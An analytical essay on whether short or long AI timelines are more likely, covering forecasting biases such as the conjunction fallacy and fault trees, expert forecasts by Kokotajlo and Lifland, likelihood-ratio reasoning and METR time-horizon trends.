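The following outline is an illustration, not a forecast. In it, transformative AI arrives when AI has doubled the rate of technological progress. The root cause of the delay is that AI learns well from tasks a computer can check, but badly from the few attempts that real work allows.

In **2027**, progress on well-specified tasks stays about twice as fast as before October 2025. The best 80% time horizon on software tasks reaches about 95 hours by December. AI companies still need people to decide what to research, because their models can't learn much from a handful of large experiments.

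**2028–29.** Companies find that practice on short tasks no longer makes models much better at long ones, and the doubling time lengthens to 25 months. Customers outside software are disappointed. AI shares crash in late 2028, and investment by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft falls to about $800 billion in 2029.

**2030–32.** Spending stays flat. AI is a profitable, ordinary tool. About 60% of American firms use it by the end of 2032, the share expected if adoption kept rising by half a percentage point a month. By then the time horizon is about 500 hours, or three months of work.

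**2033–36.** Chips have kept getting cheaper at the present rate, so a flat budget buys 15 times as much computing power in 2036 as it did in 2028, and many more groups can afford large experiments. Several find methods that partly enable AI to learn from few attempts. The time horizon reaches 2,000 hours at the end of 2036, and the first automated coder appears.

**2037–41.** Investors return. AI that matches the best human experts requires a thousand times as much effective compute as the automated coder. Effective compute grows tenfold a year, so this AI arrives at the end of 2039. Laboratories and engineering firms need two more years to reorganise their work around it.

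| Date | What the outline predicts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | An 80% time horizon of 50–200 hours on software tasks | A leading AI company does without most of its human researchers, and its progress doesn't slow |
| End of 2029 | The four big spenders invest $0.6–1.1 trillion a year | They invest more than $1.5 trillion |
| End of 2032 | A time horizon of 300–900 hours, with 50–70% of American firms using AI | In unfamiliar office jobs, AI improves as much over six months as new employees do |
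| End of 2036 | A time horizon of 1,000–4,000 hours and the first automated coder | The time horizon is still below 500 hours, which would make 2041 too early |
| End of 2041 | A dollar buys twice as much computing power each year, instead of 1.4 times, and other technologies speed up similarly | Chips, batteries and medicines improve no faster than in the 2020s |

If each of the five predictions had a 50% chance of coming true when the earlier ones did, all five would come true about 3% of the time.

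The outline is weakest in 2028, and a critic with short timelines would probably start there. Flat spending can explain a doubling time of at most 18 months, and spending keeps rising until the crash, so the shortage of practice has to explain most of the slowdown. An AI that reliably does more than two weeks of software work might also find a way around that shortage.

The crash is the natural place for a branch. Suppose investors return at the end of 2030, when the time horizon is about 260 hours, and their money restores the old doubling time of four months. The automated coder arrives at the end of 2031. If the remaining steps still take five years, transformative AI arrives at the end of 2036, just early enough to count as a short timeline. To keep the arrival in 2041, the writer has to explain why companies couldn't use the money to buy enough practice on real work.

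## Why is it hard to say whether short or long timelines are more likely?

Any story as detailed as the 2041 outline is unlikely to come true, so the outline's low probability doesn't make long timelines improbable. To compare short and long timelines, we need the total probability of all the routes to each, including routes nobody has written down. People are bad at estimating such totals, and many published forecasts answer different questions.

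### One story against a whole class

In Forethought's essay, Toby Ord takes Daniel Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast for top-expert-dominating AI and divides it by American presidential terms.

| Period | Chance of arrival | Average chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 to January 2029 | 28% | About 10% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 8.8% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 3.3% |
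| After January 2037 | 24% | 0.8%, if spread evenly over 30 years |

Even one of the best-known advocates of short timelines gave almost a quarter of his probability to a long one. He put 63% on the years up to January 2033 and 24% on the years after January 2037, which makes a short timeline 2.6 times as likely as a long one. The ratio rises to 3.2 if everything up to the end of 2036 counts as short.

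A scenario has to name a date, though. On these numbers, the chance of arrival is 8.8% in 2031 and 0.8% in 2041, so a scenario set in 2031 starts out 11 times as likely as one set in 2041. The ratio depends on how we spread the 24% chance of arrival after January 2037. Ord puts Kokotajlo's 90th percentile about 25 years away, which leaves 14% for the 14 years or so after that date. That is 1% a year, which lowers the ratio to about 9 to 1.

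The later story also needs more detail because it covers more years. Suppose the 2031 story makes three dated predictions and the 2041 story makes five, and each prediction has a 50% chance of being right if the earlier ones were. The two extra predictions make the 2041 story four times less likely, so the 2031 story's advantage grows from 11 to 1 to 44 to 1. Yet the odds between short and long timelines are still only about 3 to 1. Each long story is less likely mainly because there are so many long stories.

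The 2041 story would also seem more likely to someone who had reached January 2037 without seeing such AI. That person could rule out an earlier arrival, which the forecast gave a 76% chance, and the chance of an arrival in 2041 would rise from 0.8% to 3.3%. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have moved their dates earlier since he made this forecast, but the same arithmetic applies to anyone who thinks a long timeline is possible.

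### How detail makes a story seem likelier

The probability that two events both happen can't be higher than the probability of either one, which is known as the conjunction rule. Adding a detail to a story therefore can't make it more likely, but people often think the more detailed version is more likely.

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described to students a woman called Linda, who was 31, single and outspoken, had studied philosophy, and had cared deeply about discrimination. The great majority thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. Even doctoral students who had taken advanced courses in probability and decision theory made this error.

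The two psychologists then tested forecasts by asking 245 students in April 1982 to estimate the chances of various events in 1983. Some students saw only an outcome, while others saw the same outcome with a possible cause. In July 1982, they repeated the test with 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. The students judged the flood in the table, and the congress participants judged the break in diplomatic relations.

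| Outcome in 1983 | Average estimate for the outcome alone | Added cause | Average estimate for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% | A Russian invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |

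*Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on the psychology of prediction, points out that each person saw only one version, so the result can't come from people reading "suspend relations" as "suspend relations without an invasion". People also make the error when they have money at stake. In another experiment, participants could win $25 if a sequence of colours they had chosen came up in rolls of a die. Of those who played for real money, 65% chose a sequence that contained a shorter one on offer, so it could win only if the shorter one did too.

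People make this error more often when one detail seems to cause another. When Tversky and Kahneman asked about a randomly chosen man, 58% of students thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the question combined one man's heart attack with an unrelated man's age, 29% made the equivalent error. They suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together. Someone reading *AI 2027* might ask whether superintelligence would follow if a company automated coding in early 2027, and forget to ask how likely the automation was.

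We can't use these experiments to calculate how much readers overestimate the probability of an AI scenario. The forecasters chose from nine categories and were judging events with probabilities well below 1%, so we shouldn't apply the same factor to a 20% estimate. But the direction of the error is clear, and it probably favours short timelines, because most detailed scenarios have transformative AI arriving early. Eli Lifland told AXRP that a scenario feels more pressing or real to readers than an abstract argument does. That helps a writer get attention, but readers may mistake the feeling for evidence.

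The team behind *AI 2027* thought some of its details were unlikely. Lifland recalls that they gave the particular goals the scenario's AIs adopt a chance of perhaps 10 or 20%. They had to choose something, and any other specific choice would also have been unlikely.

People make the conjunction error much less often when asked about frequencies. A forecaster could imagine 100 possible futures, count those in which transformative AI arrives after 2036, and then count how many of those include an investment crash. The second number obviously can't exceed the first.

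Tversky and Kahneman also warn that scenarios make a plan's success look more likely than its failure, because success follows one path of likely steps while failure can happen in many unlikely ways. If a plan has seven steps and each has a 90% chance of working, the whole plan has only a 48% chance. Each way of failing seems too unlikely to write a scenario about, but together they are more likely than success. A short timeline resembles such a plan if it needs money, chips, research and politics all to go well. The comparison is imperfect, since AI companies can try other routes when one fails, and some failures would delay them by only a year.

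### How lists make a class seem likelier

Sceptics usually argue from lists of obstacles rather than from stories, but lists can mislead too. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts all the ways a system could fail into branches. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used one for a car that fails to start. Its main branches included the battery, the ignition, the fuel system and vandalism, and the last was "all other problems".

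One group of experienced mechanics saw the full tree, imagined 100 cases of a car that wouldn't start, and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Another group saw the tree without three of its main branches. If those branches accounted for 40 cases in the full tree, the second group should have added about 40 to "all other problems". But *Fault Trees* reports that people were quite insensitive to what was missing. People also gave a branch more importance when they saw it as two branches, although adding detail to the tree as a whole had only small effects.

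Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested several explanations for the missing cases. The main one was that people didn't think of causes they weren't shown. Uncertainty about which branch a cause belonged to made the problem worse. Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler later developed support theory, a general account in which people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Listing an event's components therefore usually raises its judged probability.

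A forecaster might give a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives after 2036. But if we ask her separately for the chance that it is delayed past 2036 by an investment crash, a war over Taiwan, a missing idea, slow adoption, an international agreement or anything else, her answers might add up to 35%. People who have just studied the causes of delay one by one have therefore probably raised their estimate of a long timeline by more than the evidence justifies. Someone who has read only *AI 2027* may make the opposite mistake and give too little probability to causes of delay that the story omits.

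*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how slightly overestimating the probability of each of many routes to an outcome can produce a large error in the total. Suppose a forecaster lists eight independent causes of a long delay and gives each a 10% chance. Adding them gives 80%, but several could happen at once, so the chance of at least one is 57%. If the true chance of each is 5%, the chance of at least one is 34%.

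Few people can reliably tell a 5% chance from a 10% one, so adding up the chances of many possible causes of a long timeline can overestimate the total. According to the post, people rarely do this sum explicitly, and instead say that "the case for X is disjunctive", meaning that X could happen in many ways. This makes the overestimate harder to notice. The causes of a long timeline also tend to occur together, which further lowers the chance that at least one of them occurs.

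### Multiplying down to less than 1%

Splitting an event into necessary steps can make it seem much less likely than it is. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) lists ten steps that must happen before AI can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour. It estimates the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have succeeded.

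| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build good, cheap robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
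| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The last five steps, which concern disasters and politics, lower the estimate much less than the first five. The probabilities of the last five multiply to 38%, and those of the first five to about 1%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low result. A forecaster who won't go above 80% on any step can't get a result above 11%, however promising AI looks. They invite readers to substitute their own numbers and predict that those readers will struggle to get above 10%.

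One commenter objected that the calculation requires too many things to go well separately. Much better algorithms could make up for expensive chips, for example. The commenter compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five normally distributed numbers exceeds its mean by requiring each number to exceed its own mean. That gives 1 in 32, but the correct answer is 1 in 2, because high numbers can offset low ones. The commenter later withdrew part of this criticism, because the paper's cost estimate allows for AI much more efficient than the brain.

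Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that their probabilities are already conditional. They would give a much lower chance to a massive expansion of chip production if they weren't assuming that AI was otherwise on track. Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid in principle, but they are hard to estimate because each success should change what we expect from every later step.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI is easy, in which case each of five steps has a 90% chance of success. Otherwise AI is hard, and each step has a 30% chance. The chance that all five steps succeed is 18%, nearly all of it from the case where AI is easy. Each step has a 48% chance on average, but multiplying five 48% chances together gives only 2.5%. That is too low because each success is evidence that AI is easy, so each step's chance, given that the earlier ones succeeded, rises from 48% to 64%, 78%, 85% and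 88%.

The probabilities in the table don't rise like this. They could still be right, because some steps may be much harder than others. But few people would raise their estimate from 48% to 88% over five steps without prompting, so the result is probably too low even if each number looks reasonable.

The two sides also disagree about the steps themselves. The reader thought an AI would learn quickly if tens of thousands of copies ran at once. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered that this works for board games but not for tasks like driving, and one of them found it hard to imagine an AI becoming the world's best swimming teacher by practising on huge numbers of children. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about board games and driving.

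Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks the possibility of automating research matters more than any of this, because it would radically shorten the wait for AGI. If he is right, success at the first few steps would make cheaper chips and better robots much more likely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agree that AI able to do AI research more cheaply than people could speed up progress enormously. They still gave robots only a 60% chance and the expansion of chips and power 46%, which seems low for a world that already has such AI.

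Their 0.4% is also for a much more demanding event than most forecasts of transformative AI consider. They expected stunning progress over the following 20 years. AI could double the rate of technological progress without being able to do a plumber's work cheaply, so the figure doesn't imply a 99.6% chance that transformative AI in Ord's sense arrives after 2043.

### Different questions produce different dates

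Wording can change a forecast by decades. In the AI Impacts survey, the median forecasts for two similar events were 2047 and 2116. Sarma and colleagues report that changing how a question is framed can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years, even if the definition of the event stays the same. For example, researchers can ask for the year by which an event is 50% likely, or for the chance that it happens by a given year. A shift of that size could move someone's median from 2033 to 2045, from a short timeline to a long one, without any change in the evidence.

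AGI may not have a clear arrival date. Ord compares it to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan to walk into the cloud and climb above it, but the mist thickens so gradually on the way up that they can't agree when they have entered it. In February 2026, a piece in *Nature* argued that the best AI systems already counted as AGI. Ord sets a higher bar but thinks the matter is debatable. Two people could therefore agree about everything AI will do in the next 20 years and still give different dates for AGI.

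Many forecasts also depend on assumptions that readers overlook. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues clarified that their forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. On that assumption, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an automated coder by April 2030. If he also thought there was a 25% chance of a deliberate slowdown long enough to delay the automated coder past 2036, his overall chance for April 2030 would be 68%. His early-2026 forecast predates the clarification, so it isn't clear how much of the 24% chance he gave to dates after January 2037 comes from deliberate slowdowns.

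The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 uses a different condition, that AGI arrives before 2100. Suppose an expert puts the chance of that at 80%. A median of 2050 then means a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the year by which she thinks AGI is 50% likely must be later. Both conditions exclude some ways AI could arrive late, which makes the forecasts earlier than the forecasters' full views. Because the conditions differ, we can't compare the two medians without first estimating the chance of a slowdown and the chance that AGI doesn't arrive before 2100.

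### One trend, several curves

Models that use the same measurements can also give very different dates. The AI Futures Project's original model extrapolated METR's time horizons, and Lifland had to decide whether each doubling would take as much effective compute as the one before. He told AXRP that he first put 45% on each doubling taking the same amount, 45% on each taking less and 10% on each taking more. He later put about 90% on each taking less.

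Lifland expects doublings of AI's time horizon to get easier eventually, mainly because he expects AI eventually to beat the best people at essentially every task, however long. Its time horizon would then be infinite, which could never happen if every doubling took the same amount of time. He also thinks an AI that can do a 100-year task needs few new skills for a 500-year task, whereas going from one minute to five minutes requires many. Some people point out that the trend has already sped up, but Lifland gives this only a little weight because he would expect doublings to get easier eventually whatever the recent data looked like.

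A small difference in this assumption has large effects. Suppose the longest 80% time horizon was 3.1 hours in May 2026, the next doubling takes four months, and effective compute keeps growing at a steady rate. The table shows when AI would reach time horizons of one, ten and 100 working years.

| Each doubling takes | One year | Ten years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less than the last | Mid-2028 | Late 2028 | Early 2029 |
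| 1% less | Spring 2029 | Spring 2030 | Spring 2031 |
| The same | Mid-2029 | Mid-2030 | Autumn 2031 |
| 10% more | Early 2031 | Early 2034 | Spring 2038 |

If each doubling of AI's time horizon takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon would become infinite in a little over three years, so the length an automated coder needs hardly affects when one arrives. If each doubling takes 10% more time, the required length matters a great deal, and a requirement of 100 years puts the automated coder's arrival after 2036. People also disagree widely about what length is required.

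All these dates would move later if growth in effective compute slowed, which Lifland expects to happen if AGI doesn't arrive within a few years.

In August, the group added two other ways to estimate when an automated coder would arrive, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. Lifland and colleagues were surprised that all three methods gave similar dates, and found this somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the inputs and used the same model for the rest of the calculation.

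Kokotajlo, Brendan Halstead and Lifland built the model together and forecast the same event on the same assumption, but their forecasts were still far apart. Their medians were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. The dates by which they were 90% confident it would happen were much further apart: April 2030, January 2050 and October 2070. Most of their disagreement was therefore about how likely a very long wait is, the part of the forecast that recent data does least to settle. More generally, Sarma and colleagues write that people with similar training in the same organisations often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

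### What people choose to emphasise

People don't talk about possible futures in proportion to how likely they are. Ord says that people who worry about AI talk about transformative AI arriving within a few years because that would matter so much, even if they don't expect it. He has a similar reason for caring about early arrival. He thinks AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, so work on it now may achieve more.

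This is sensible, but it can mislead listeners. On Kokotajlo's numbers, the period up to January 2029 and the period after January 2037 had similar probabilities, 28% and 24%. If a speaker considers preparation for the early period three times as important, and divides a talk in proportion to probability times importance, the early period gets 3.5 times as much time as the late one. A listener who takes this as a measure of probability will think long timelines are much less likely than the speaker does.

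Sceptics can give the opposite impression by stressing the most likely outcome. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. If he told a government minister only that it probably won't arrive within five years, he would be telling the truth, but the minister might conclude that there is no need to prepare.

Naming a single year can hide how uncertain a forecast is. When Kokotajlo's median was four years away, Ord thought almost everyone would take "four years" to mean three to five. He imagines a policymaker who sees the whole distribution and concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea about the timing. Ord considers this a pretty good summary, though it understates how much information the forecast contains.

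### Should everyone's distribution be broad?

Given this disagreement, Ord argues that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Anyone confident in a narrow range of years, he argues, must think it very unlikely that informed people who disagree understand the question better. But when equally capable people disagree, the others are right about half the time. Those who disagree also come from different fields, and no individual can judge all their evidence and rules of thumb.

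His second argument is that the experts' own distributions are broad. He cites 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Erdil and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra of when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but the distributions had the same skewed shape and overlapped a lot. Ord thinks averaging the three would be a reasonable approach. He also cites Epoch AI's 2023 summary of leading forecasts, in which every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

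The first argument depends on treating the experts as equals, and there are good reasons not to. The METR researchers who spent eleven weeks at Anthropic saw evidence that outsiders still can't see, so their views deserve extra weight on how much AI speeds up research there, but not on how quickly hospitals will adopt AI. Anthropic's own staff know even more about their work, but they may also be too impressed by it, and many of them would profit if investors believed them.

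Counting each forecaster equally also gives too much weight to people who influence one another. Even if they disagree about the dates, three forecasters who share a model provide less independent evidence than three who have never met. An average can be out of date, too. The survey answers from 2023 and the forecasts in Epoch AI's summary predate almost everything AI has done in mathematics and programming, so averaging them with the forecasts of November 2026 would include opinions that some of the forecasters no longer hold.

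Ideally, we would base the weights on forecasters' past accuracy. But Sarma and colleagues point out that the field lacks forecasts with known outcomes, which we would need to check whether events that people call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Someone who correctly predicted rapid progress until 2026 may have understood its causes, or may always expect rapid progress. Short-term forecasts of benchmark results are easier to score, but they don't test views about what could cause a 20-year delay.

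We can still calculate how much the weights matter. Suppose one forecaster gives a long timeline a 10% chance and another gives it 60%. With equal weights, the combined chance is 35%, so short timelines are favoured by about 2 to 1. If we trust the first forecaster four times as much, the combined chance falls to 20%, and short timelines are favoured by 4 to 1. Even if we trust the first forecaster 19 times as much, the combined chance is still 12.5%, which favours short timelines by 7 to 1.

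This supports Ord's conclusion more than his argument for it. We don't have to treat the experts as equals, because a long timeline still has a substantial chance even if we weight them very unequally. But the odds between short and long timelines more than triple in this example, and we can't determine the right weights from the case for broad distributions.

Ord also warns against using this uncertainty as an excuse to believe the timeline one prefers. He compares someone who does this to a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as if it won't because experts also consider it credible that there will be no eruption.

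## What evidence would move the odds?

Forecasters who start with a broad distribution can narrow it as evidence comes in, but much of the news about AI should barely change their forecasts. An impressive new model supports a short timeline only if people who expect long timelines thought such a model less likely than people who expect short ones did.

### Likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one view over another. It is the probability of the evidence if the first view is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

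Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast put 63% on dates up to January 2033 and 24% on dates after January 2037. If we leave out the four years in between, the odds are 63 to 24 in favor of a short timeline, and the long timeline's share is 28%. Suppose something happens that had a 60% chance if timelines are short and a 30% chance if they are long. The odds double to 126 to 24, and the long timeline's share falls to 16%. If the event had a 60% chance in both cases, the odds would stay the same, however remarkable the event was.

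Lowering the long share to 5% would take a ratio of about 7, or three independent pieces of evidence with a ratio of 2 each. Test results often aren't independent, because a new model often improves on many tests at once. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that scores on mathematics and computer-use tests tend to rise along with scores on coding tests. Treating five such results as independent evidence, each with a ratio of 1.5, would multiply the odds by 7.6, even though one improvement may explain all five.

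People can also mistake results they should already have expected for new evidence. When METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, many forecasters moved their dates earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi complains that much of this shift was people making updates they should have made months before, and asks what they had expected METR to find.

He is partly right, but an outside check is stronger evidence than a company's own claim. Suppose a company would report a large speed-up 90% of the time if it were real and 60% of the time if it weren't. Its report would multiply the odds that the speed-up is real by only 1.5. If outside investigators would report the speed-up 80% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it weren't, their report would multiply the odds by 4.

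### Which views does a passed benchmark count against?

In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict that AI would soon succeed in mathematics. Todd recalls that Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus thinks today's methods lack something essential, so AI's later results are strong evidence against his version of that view. They are little evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because they expect slow economic effects even if AI's abilities improve rapidly.

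Suppose a forecaster in early 2025 considers three possibilities and estimates, under each, the chance that AI will solve a famous open problem in mathematics by the end of 2026. AI then solves such a problem.

| View | Probability before | Chance of the result on this view | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short timeline | 50% | 50% | 65% |
| Long, because a method is missing | 25% | 10% | 6% |
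| Long, because diffusion is slow | 25% | 45% | 29% |

The total probability of a long timeline falls from 50% to 35%, and nearly all that remains comes from slow diffusion. The probability of slow diffusion rises slightly because that of the missing-method view falls so much.

A sceptic can reply that mathematics never needed the ability they think AI lacks, since a computer can check a proof. That defence is fair if they said so before the result. If they add it afterwards, they have adopted a narrower view and should ask how likely that view seemed beforehand.

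Benchmark results in 2025 did little to show whether short or long timelines are more likely. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, had asked 421 people to forecast that year's results. Those who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 gave higher forecasts than the others, but Epoch AI found that the two groups were about equally accurate. The group with longer timelines did slightly better, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Because 90% of respondents expected such machines by 2040, the survey barely tested people with very long timelines.

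As a better test of whether today's methods are enough, Sarma and colleagues suggest looking at models whose training runs cost $10 billion or more. Both sides expect those models to score higher on benchmarks, so it is more useful to check whether they can handle unfamiliar tasks and long chains of reasoning. The dispute about diffusion may be harder to settle gradually, because fast adoption with little visible economic effect could mean either that AI spreads slowly through the economy or that large gains are still coming.

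### What does waiting do?

Time without transformative AI is also evidence. If it hasn't arrived by January 2033, the earlier years, to which Kokotajlo gives 63%, are ruled out. That leaves 13% for the next four years and 24% for the years after them, so the probability of a long timeline rises from 24% to 65% (24/37).

| No arrival by January of | Chance of arrival after January 2037 |
|---|---|
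| 2029 | 33% |
| 2031 | 44% |
| 2033 | 65% |
| 2035 | 79% |

These figures spread the probability evenly within each presidential term. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2029, the probability of long timelines rises by only nine percentage points, so people who treat one quiet year as a refutation of short timelines are overreacting. If it still hasn't arrived by 2033, the probability rises a lot, even for someone who started out expecting AI very soon.

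The calculation assumes that the forecaster learns nothing except that the event hasn't happened. If a company had built an automated coder in 2032 and its research was speeding up, most of the remaining probability would belong in the next few years. If governments had stopped large training runs in 2029, the event's absence in 2033 would be weak evidence about how hard the technical problem is.

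Waiting also gives evidence about which forecasters to trust. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an automated coder by April 2030, while Eli Lifland gave about 50%. If companies go as fast as they can and there is still no automated coder by then, someone who had trusted the two equally should give Lifland's forecast about five times as much weight as Kokotajlo's, because Lifland gave that outcome about a 50% chance and Kokotajlo gave it 10%.

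### How accurate have forecasts been?

Several groups have compared forecasts of AI progress with what happened. The 2025 figures below are medians from the AI Digest survey, except for AI-assisted work, which Todd takes from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Todd also supplies the 2026 revenue forecast and the mathematics forecast. The time-horizon forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Annualised revenue is a month's revenue multiplied by 12.

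| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench score (cybersecurity tasks), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified score (fixing software), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
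| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
| Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours by May |
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (AI researchers) | September 2026, if OpenAI's proof holds up |

The forecast of time horizons became outdated fastest. When the institute began its survey on 20 April, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. METR published the 3.1-hour result on 8 May, before the survey closed. The median expert expected AI to reach eight hours in 2030. If the horizon doubles every four months from 3.1 hours in May, it will reach eight hours by about the end of October 2026. Even at the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it will get there in early 2027.

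The panel's views about AI's importance have moved less. The Forecasting Research Institute asks members to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Such small changes may be sensible if panel members think impact depends mainly on diffusion, or the members may have been slow to learn from their mistakes.

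Todd also scored his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It had already reached 94% by September 2026. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem by the end of 2027. He blames part of his error on expecting progress to fall halfway between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one since. The leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, anyone who expected their predictions for the next six months to come true in six to 18 months would have done well.

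But Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. The record is therefore evidence against people who thought AI's abilities would improve slowly, but little evidence against those who thought the economy would absorb those abilities slowly. The main exception is revenue, which measures what customers will pay for and grew faster than even enthusiasts expected.

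### How fast has reality moved compared with *AI 2027*?

The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, twice. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measured progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion, but scores on SWE-bench Verified were well behind, at 74.5% in mid-2025 against a predicted 85%.

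The team got 65% by averaging over categories, because seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%. The result for time horizons also depends on which forecast it is compared with. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the team's original model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the team's published curve, which contained an error.

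By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put progress at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, and Kokotajlo used 75% in his forecast. At 75%, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. The estimate rose from 65% to 75% partly because the team had dropped some old predictions from the comparison, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had gone badly. The team also judged the scenario's mid-2026 chapter to be less accurate. In that chapter, the Chinese government merges its AI projects and makes computing power a high priority, which doesn't seem to have happened.

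Progress at 75% of the scenario's pace is much faster than most people with long timelines would have predicted in 2025, so it favours short timelines. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the scenario's largest claims are about 2027, when AI is supposed to automate research and accelerate progress. Real progress could continue at three quarters of the scenario's pace until then and still diverge from it afterwards.

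### Dates that moved later, then earlier

The group has also published its past forecasts. The dates below are medians for AGI, by which Kokotajlo and Lifland mean top-expert-dominating AI. Forecasts made up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that Kokotajlo and colleagues reported in April.

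| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their dates for the automated coder earlier over the same months. Kokotajlo's went from late 2029 in January to mid-2028 in April and November 2027 in August. Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030 and then January 2030. In April they gave several reasons, including a new version of METR's measurements and strong results from new models. They had also cut their estimate of how long a time horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5.

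Good forecasts should move in both directions, because a forecaster who knew which way the next revision would go should make it immediately. Such changes therefore don't show that the forecasts are worthless, as critics sometimes claim. The size of the changes is more worrying. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved later by about three and a half years between January 2025 and January 2026, then earlier by a year and a half within about three months. Anyone relying on the latest date should expect it to move by a year or more again.

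Some news coverage has misreported Kokotajlo's forecasts. In October, Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI to 2034 in January. His January median was December 2030, and by October he had moved it earlier. In January, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), an Inc magazine article, had given 2034 as his date for superintelligence, a later milestone. The AI Futures Project complained at the time that several newspapers had mistaken the default result on its website, which used Lifland's numbers, for Kokotajlo's view.

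Observer (2026) reported in April that the group expected AGI between 2029 and 2032. That range looks more like the group's February dates for automating coding than its dates for AGI.

### Why METR's trend is getting hard to read

METR's time horizons have been the most closely watched evidence in this debate. They doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, and by April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the doubling time was about four months.

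To estimate a time horizon, METR gives a model a set of tasks and fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. If a model succeeds at nearly everything in the set, its horizon is longer than most of the tasks, so the estimate depends on a few long tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve.

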